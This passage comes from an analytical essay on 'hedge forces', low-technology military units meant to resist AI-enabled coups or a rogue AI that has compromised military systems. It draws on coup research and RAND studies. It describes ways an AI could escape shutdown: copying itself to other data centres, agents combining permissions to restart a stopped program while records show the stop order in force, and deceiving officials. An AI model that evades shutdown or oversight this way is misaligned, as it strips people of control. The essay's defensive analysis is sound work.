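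Discipline in communications is the condition that other forces could most easily copy. Dani's 20-second rule, Van Riper's couriers and the tunnel telephones all cost little, and modern units could adopt similar habits without giving up their equipment. The Russian case shows that these habits matter more than the age of the device, since an old radio used carelessly is worse than a new one.

These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember surprising victories. Suppose the side with simpler technology wins 10 of 100 wars. If historians and journalists write about 8 of those 10 upsets but only 9 of the 90 expected defeats, a reader who finds those 17 cases will conclude that the simpler side wins almost half the time. War games have the same problem. A year before Millennium Challenge, Van Riper played another exercise in which the controllers told him that the Americans had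 destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Zenko writes that the American commander had never known where they were. Few people cite that game, though its result was at least as artificial as the sinking of the fleet in Millennium Challenge.

None of the opponents in these cases was an AI that had seized a military, and the difference may be large. NATO avoided flying over Bosnia for political reasons, which made its routes predictable, and it never let its pilots bomb some of the most troublesome radars in Montenegro. Western governments left Afghanistan partly because their voters had tired of the war. An AI system pursuing its own aims might have no such political limits, and plotters using an AI loyal to them might have fewer. *1+1 ≠ 2* calls analogue warfare an "untested equaliser" in large wars between high-technology armies.

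A hedge force resisting its own country's compromised army would also gain less from knowing the terrain. The Serbs knew their valleys better than NATO did, and Hamas knew its tunnels better than Israel did, but the compromised army would have the same maps as the hedge force and probably the building plans of the hedge force's bunkers.

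## What a hedge force could do in an emergency, and who would control it

Low-technology forces have mostly done well when they had a limited job and time to prepare. A hedge force would also need a definite mission before anyone could decide its size or equipment, because soldiers guarding a parliament need different weapons and supplies from soldiers shutting down a data centre. Nobody seems to have published sizes for such units, so the figures in the table are rough estimates.

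| Mission | Smallest useful force | Time available | Likeliest way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the government against a coup | Two or three battalions near the capital, about 2,000 soldiers | Hours | Its commanders join the plot or wait to see who wins |
| Shut down or retake data centres, power and communications sites | About 30 soldiers and technicians per site, or 600 for 20 sites | Minutes to hours | The AI has already copied itself elsewhere |
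| Keep a threat of retaliation | One missile submarine at sea, which takes a fleet of three or four | Weeks | Leaders don't know whom to retaliate against |
| Hold ground until digital forces recover | A brigade of about 4,500 for each port or airfield | Weeks to months | Supplies run out first |
| Deter an attempt | Enough units that plotters can't be sure of disabling them all | Years | Plotters act before the force is ready, or wait until a government cuts it |

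### Why a few battalions can decide a coup

A few battalions have been enough for a coup because most soldiers stay out of it. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, explains why in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. The book argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and important buildings to make it look as if they have already won. Even if two-thirds of the army opposes them, those soldiers may not know how many others agree, and asking is dangerous.

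One unit that openly resists a coup can lead others to resist. Suppose ten commanders all oppose the coup, but the first will resist only if he sees one other unit resisting, the second only if he sees two, and so on. If nobody starts, all ten stay in barracks. If a hedge battalion refuses to accept the coup, the first commander joins it, the second then sees two units resisting and joins too, and the rest follow in turn until all ten have joined. But a hedge battalion that sided with the plotters could start the same process in their favour.

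Other soldiers have to find out that the battalion is resisting, so a hedge force would need its own transmitter and messengers. It would also help if people could see its soldiers outside the parliament, because AI can fake a broadcast more easily than a crowd's view of a building. Holding the broadcasters doesn't guarantee success, however. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* criticises Singh's emphasis on controlling information, pointing out that soldiers held broadcasters in Turkey in 2016 and their coup still failed.

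Automation weakens the hedge's influence over the rest of the army. Davidson estimates that plotters could succeed with 10 per cent of military systems secretly loyal to them if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Machines designed to do nothing in such a crisis would not join the resistance, however many units resisted. The hedge could appeal only to their human commanders, and if that failed it would face the disloyal 10 per cent alone. With 2 per cent of the army's numbers and equally good weapons, it would have one twenty-fifth of the plotters' fighting strength under Lanchester's square law.

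A hedge force would also have little time to act. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which the soldiers eventually handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied. Plotters would have less reason to give way later if their AI could do the work of officials and workers who refused to cooperate.

The hedge's soldiers should at least have a motive to fight. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, Erica De Bruin (2018) found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who *counterbalance* their armies with separate forces such as presidential guards and militias, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist. According to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her later book, these soldiers fear that a new regime would disband them. A hedge force would have particular reason to fear this, since plotters with an obedient automated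 army would have no use for soldiers who can refuse orders.

### Turning off the machines

Soldiers can shut down a data centre by cutting its power and fuel, without understanding the AI inside. Retaking one intact is harder, because they would need technicians who could disconnect the compromised systems and keep the others running.

Soldiers sent to a data centre to stop a rogue AI might easily arrive too late. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that a rogue AI could quickly copy itself to others. If a model's files took up one terabyte (an illustrative figure), a connection of ten gigabits per second would transfer them in about 13 minutes. A truck travelling 30 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour would take half an hour. The copy would still need suitable chips to run on, so the soldiers would have a better chance against an AI that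 only a few large sites could host.

Soldiers on site can also check whether the computers have really stopped. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) analyses an imaginary military computing system run by five AI agents. No agent can defeat a lawful stop order alone, but ten of the 31 possible combinations of agents can. In one case, a scheduling agent makes a standby copy of the stopped program, and an agent responsible for keeping services running starts it. The stop order doesn't cover the copy, so the official record still shows the order in force. The analysis concerns what the agents' permissions allow, not what real agents would do. A soldier guarding the disconnected power cable could prevent a restart in that building.

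The soldiers would need a list of sites, and American officials may not have a good one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which current and former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems but didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could do it. Some suggested building physical off-switches into the machines.

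### RAND on stopping a rogue AI everywhere

If an AI had spread around the world, closing a few buildings would not be enough. In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three methods that the United States might use alone and at short notice, and finds none reliable.

One method is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages computers. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts into a one-centimetre antenna, but a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at more than three-quarters of peak strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Nobody can know how well this would work without trying it. The pulse could also wreck the power grid people depend on, and other nuclear powers could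 mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

A second method is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer divides into three approaches.

| Approach | What it requires | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that direct traffic | Control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them foreign | The AI could set up routes through smaller networks |
| Close the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them American | Stored copies keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly |
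| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites for a full shutdown | Private cables and satellites would remain |

A hedge force could help most with the last approach. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, but Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 or 20 biggest, along with important groups of cables, would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. At 30 people per site, a brigade could occupy about 150 sites. But several of the biggest exchanges are in cities such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam and São Paulo, so American soldiers would need foreign governments to act too. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and it would also disrupt finance, public safety and other services people need.

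The third method is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or to hunt it down and delete it. Vermeer considers this more likely to work, but highly speculative. A hunter under tight human control might be too constrained to defeat the rogue AI, while one with more freedom might become a threat itself. The hunter's main advantage would be having whole data centres dedicated to it, when the rogue AI might have to steal computing power.

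Vermeer did not assess cutting power to particular data centres, but he suggests that authorities who could identify specific targets would probably prefer such measures to a nuclear pulse. These measures are also closer to what a hedge force could do. The force might also make a wider shutdown more bearable. Vermeer points out that people would have to coordinate the AI's removal without the internet. Soldiers who already used couriers and field telephones could begin at once.

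### Retaliating, holding on and deterring

A surviving submarine is useful mainly against another state. It can threaten a government that has corrupted American AI, but there is no obvious target if a rogue AI or a group of plotters in Washington is responsible.

Leaders may not know at first whether they face an attack by another state or by a rogue AI. In the RAND exercises, the players learned only after a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Until then, some of their options conflicted, because they wanted to mobilise around Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help in closing networks if a rogue AI had. The most useful retaliatory force is therefore one that can survive for weeks while investigators identify the attacker. A submarine can do this more easily than a bomber on a known runway.

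A force that holds ground also has to last until the compromised systems are repaired. Removing the 2008 worm from American military networks took nearly 14 months, while the light brigade costed earlier had shells for one month of fighting. The brigade could guard an airfield for longer if nobody attacked, but it would have to hide from an enemy with working drones, and an airfield can't be hidden. This mission makes sense if engineers can restore clean systems within weeks, but much less sense if they have to train a new AI model because every copy of the old one is compromised.

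The fifth mission is to persuade plotters not to try. Suppose a plotter would lose twice as much by failing as he would gain by succeeding. He would then act only if he thought his chance of success was above two-thirds. A hedge that lowered his estimate from 80 to 60 per cent would deter him without a fight.

The historical evidence for this effect is mixed. *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, from Hamilton College, reports De Bruin's view that counterbalancing makes coups harder to carry out but doesn't deter attempts, and can provoke new ones by angering the regular army. She found more coup attempts in the year after a ruler created a new force, though she couldn't rule out that rulers create such forces because they already expect a coup. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) cites a contrary finding that such measures reduced both attempted and successful coups.

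The risk of a coup attempt may depend on the kind of force. De Bruin found that new militias and intelligence services preceded more coup attempts, but found no significant link for presidential guards or militarised police. She also found that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. Converting an existing battalion would be cheaper than creating a rival service and would probably cause less resentment. But a battalion that still felt part of the regular army might be less willing to fight other army units.

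An AI might react differently from a human plotter. It would have no career to protect and no resentment of a rival unit, and it could be patient enough to wait until a budget cut removed the hedge.

### Who would notice?

All five missions except deterrence require someone to notice that the main force is no longer trustworthy. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary who wanted simpler critical systems, warned in 2018 that officers may be badly placed to do so. His study that year, CNAS's *Technology Roulette*, judged keeping humans in the loop to be "of little and declining benefit". Breaking Defense's article on the study, *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, explains that pilots, ship captains and missile crews see the enemy through screens that computers fill. A person with the final say over a weapon is not an independent check if the machine supplies all the information.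 The article counts light infantry among the few exceptions, which is a good argument for including them in a hedge.

Danzig thought that error mattered as much as malice. A hedge force that could act only on proof of treachery would therefore be useless against a badly designed system attacking the wrong people. The force would also have to practise taking over. Breaking Defense cites Air France flight 447, on which a small sensor fault switched off the autopilot and unexpectedly gave the crew full manual control. The pilot apparently panicked and stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board.

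A military could use human checks to find some of the failures that, unlike a blank screen, leave a system looking normal. Observers could write down what they saw at a few places each day, and officers could compare their notes with the digital map. Inspectors could count the drones in a hangar and check the total against the computer's records. Each hedge unit could also expect a coded message by courier every morning, and go on alert if it didn't arrive. None of these checks would expose a compromised model that had not yet done anything wrong.

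Tripwires also cause false alarms. Suppose a daily check gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days and detects nine in ten real compromises. If the chance of a compromise is 0.5 per cent a year, only about one alarm in 80 will be real. If the force acts only when two independent checks raise an alarm on the same day, about eleven alarms in twelve will be real, but the force will miss about a fifth of real compromises. The benefit disappears if both checks rely on the same satellite picture.

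### Getting the order out and moving in time

The order has to travel by a route the attacker doesn't control. Players in one of the RAND exercises realised that a rogue AI would probably have compromised most ordinary telecommunications, and asked for a separate trusted system. Sahoo and Shenk consider a backup route independent only if the suspect system can't alter, imitate or switch off anything the route depends on, including its power, staff and means of checking identities. A field telephone fails this test if its operator looks up the day's code words on the main network.

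Once someone has noticed the problem, the other steps can be fairly quick. If leaders take two hours to decide, a courier takes one hour to deliver the order, and the soldiers take three hours to reach their posts, the force is in place after six hours. In the RAND scenario, it took a week to establish who was responsible, 28 times as long, so better observers would save more time than faster transport.

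A hedge force could start to act before anyone was certain who was responsible for the emergency. Smith and colleagues list steps that players in their game considered sensible whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to neutralise dangerous drones and robots. A hedge force could leave its barracks and switch to couriers at the first alarm, guard important sites after a second, and use force only on a confirmed order. Leaving early matters most, because an attacker will know where the barracks are.

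Danzig cites the mobilisation of 1914 as an example of a plan that nobody could stop. The Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, and his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. A hedge force with a single all-or-nothing plan could make a false alarm much worse, particularly if a foreign government saw the force's bombers disperse and took this as preparation for war.

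### Guarding against the guards

A hedge force is least dangerous while the main force works, because 2,000 soldiers with old weapons could not defeat a modern army. If the main force is switched off, those soldiers may be the only army left. An official who controlled both the hedge force and the off-switch for autonomous weapons could falsely claim that the weapons' AI had been compromised, disable the main force and use the hedge force to take power. Different people should therefore control the hedge force and the off-switch.

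Dividing command makes it harder for one person to misuse the force, but requiring too many approvals could prevent it from acting. The table uses invented figures, giving each official an independent 5 per cent chance of being disloyal and a 30 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

| Who must approve | Chance that disloyal officials can activate the force | Chance that too few officials are within reach |
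|---|---|---|
| One commander | 5% | 30% |
| Any three of five officials | 0.1% | 16% |
| All five officials | Less than 0.0001% | 83% |

Requiring approval from any three of five people is better in both respects than relying on one commander. This advantage depends on keeping the five apart, because plotters could arrest them all at a single meeting. Approvals also restrain only soldiers who respect them, so they would not stop a colonel who had decided to seize the parliament.

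Spreading the force over many bases makes that harder for him and also helps the force survive a first strike. If an attacker has a 70 per cent chance of destroying any one base, a force at a single base has a 30 per cent chance of surviving. If the force is split equally among ten bases, the chance that at least one survives is 97 per cent, although on average only three do. One company may be enough to show that somebody is resisting, but not to protect a capital. Assembling a battalion from scattered bases could also take hours, which is a serious disadvantage in a coup but a minor one when guarding power stations.

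Legal limits are the cheapest protection, but also the easiest to ignore. Forethought tentatively suggests a rule that autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave only the human army to deal with an insurrection. This would give a human hedge force a clear peacetime role, but also make it more attractive to a plotter. A legislature could name the sites the force may occupy and make the force's orders expire after three days unless renewed. A law can't physically stop a battalion, but if soldiers act on what they expect others to do, they can use a clear limit that everyone has learned to judge when others are likely to refuse as well.

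Only dispersal works against soldiers who have already decided to disobey. Divided command and legal limits work better against a president or general who needs the soldiers' cooperation. A state would probably want all three, with a few hundred soldiers near the capital and the rest farther away.

### Would it matter against a far more capable AI?

A sceptic can argue that a superhuman AI would work around a few thousand soldiers. It could learn about the force from budgets and supply records, deceive the officials who activate it, or wait until it no longer needed anything the soldiers could reach. The RAND work gives this view some support. Many players in Smith and colleagues' scenario thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once a rogue AI had spread as far as the one they faced. Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most because good countermeasures are lacking.

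A military could face many dangers less severe than a hostile superintelligence. A president using hacked drones still has to persuade people that he has won, and a model with a planted loyalty may be no cleverer than other models. An AI that makes a disastrous mistake isn't trying to outwit anyone. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, an online forum post, argues that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also stop a rogue state or company that controlled an obedient one. A hedge force is a much weaker defence, but it might stop some of those human plotters even if it could not stop a superintelligence.

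In another RAND study, *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding strategic disaster on the way to advanced AI over winning the race to build it. They favour making the AI ecosystem more resilient and keeping leaders' long-term options open. A hedge force would fit that aim if it made the early, less capable stages of AI safer.

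The sceptic's argument still reduces the force's expected value. In the earlier cost estimate, the new National Guard brigade would justify its cost if it were worth about 2 per cent as much as a full military after a compromise. If the brigade were useless in half of all compromises because the AI was too capable, it would have to be worth about 4 per cent as much in the other half to justify the same cost.

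What a hedge force could do depends largely on whether the AI still needs people. Vermeer's most dangerous case is an AI that can survive without human maintainers. Until AI can do that, it depends on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, so soldiers who can reach those places have some leverage over it, however capable it is. Once robots can run and defend those places, a small force with rifles and field telephones could threaten very little.
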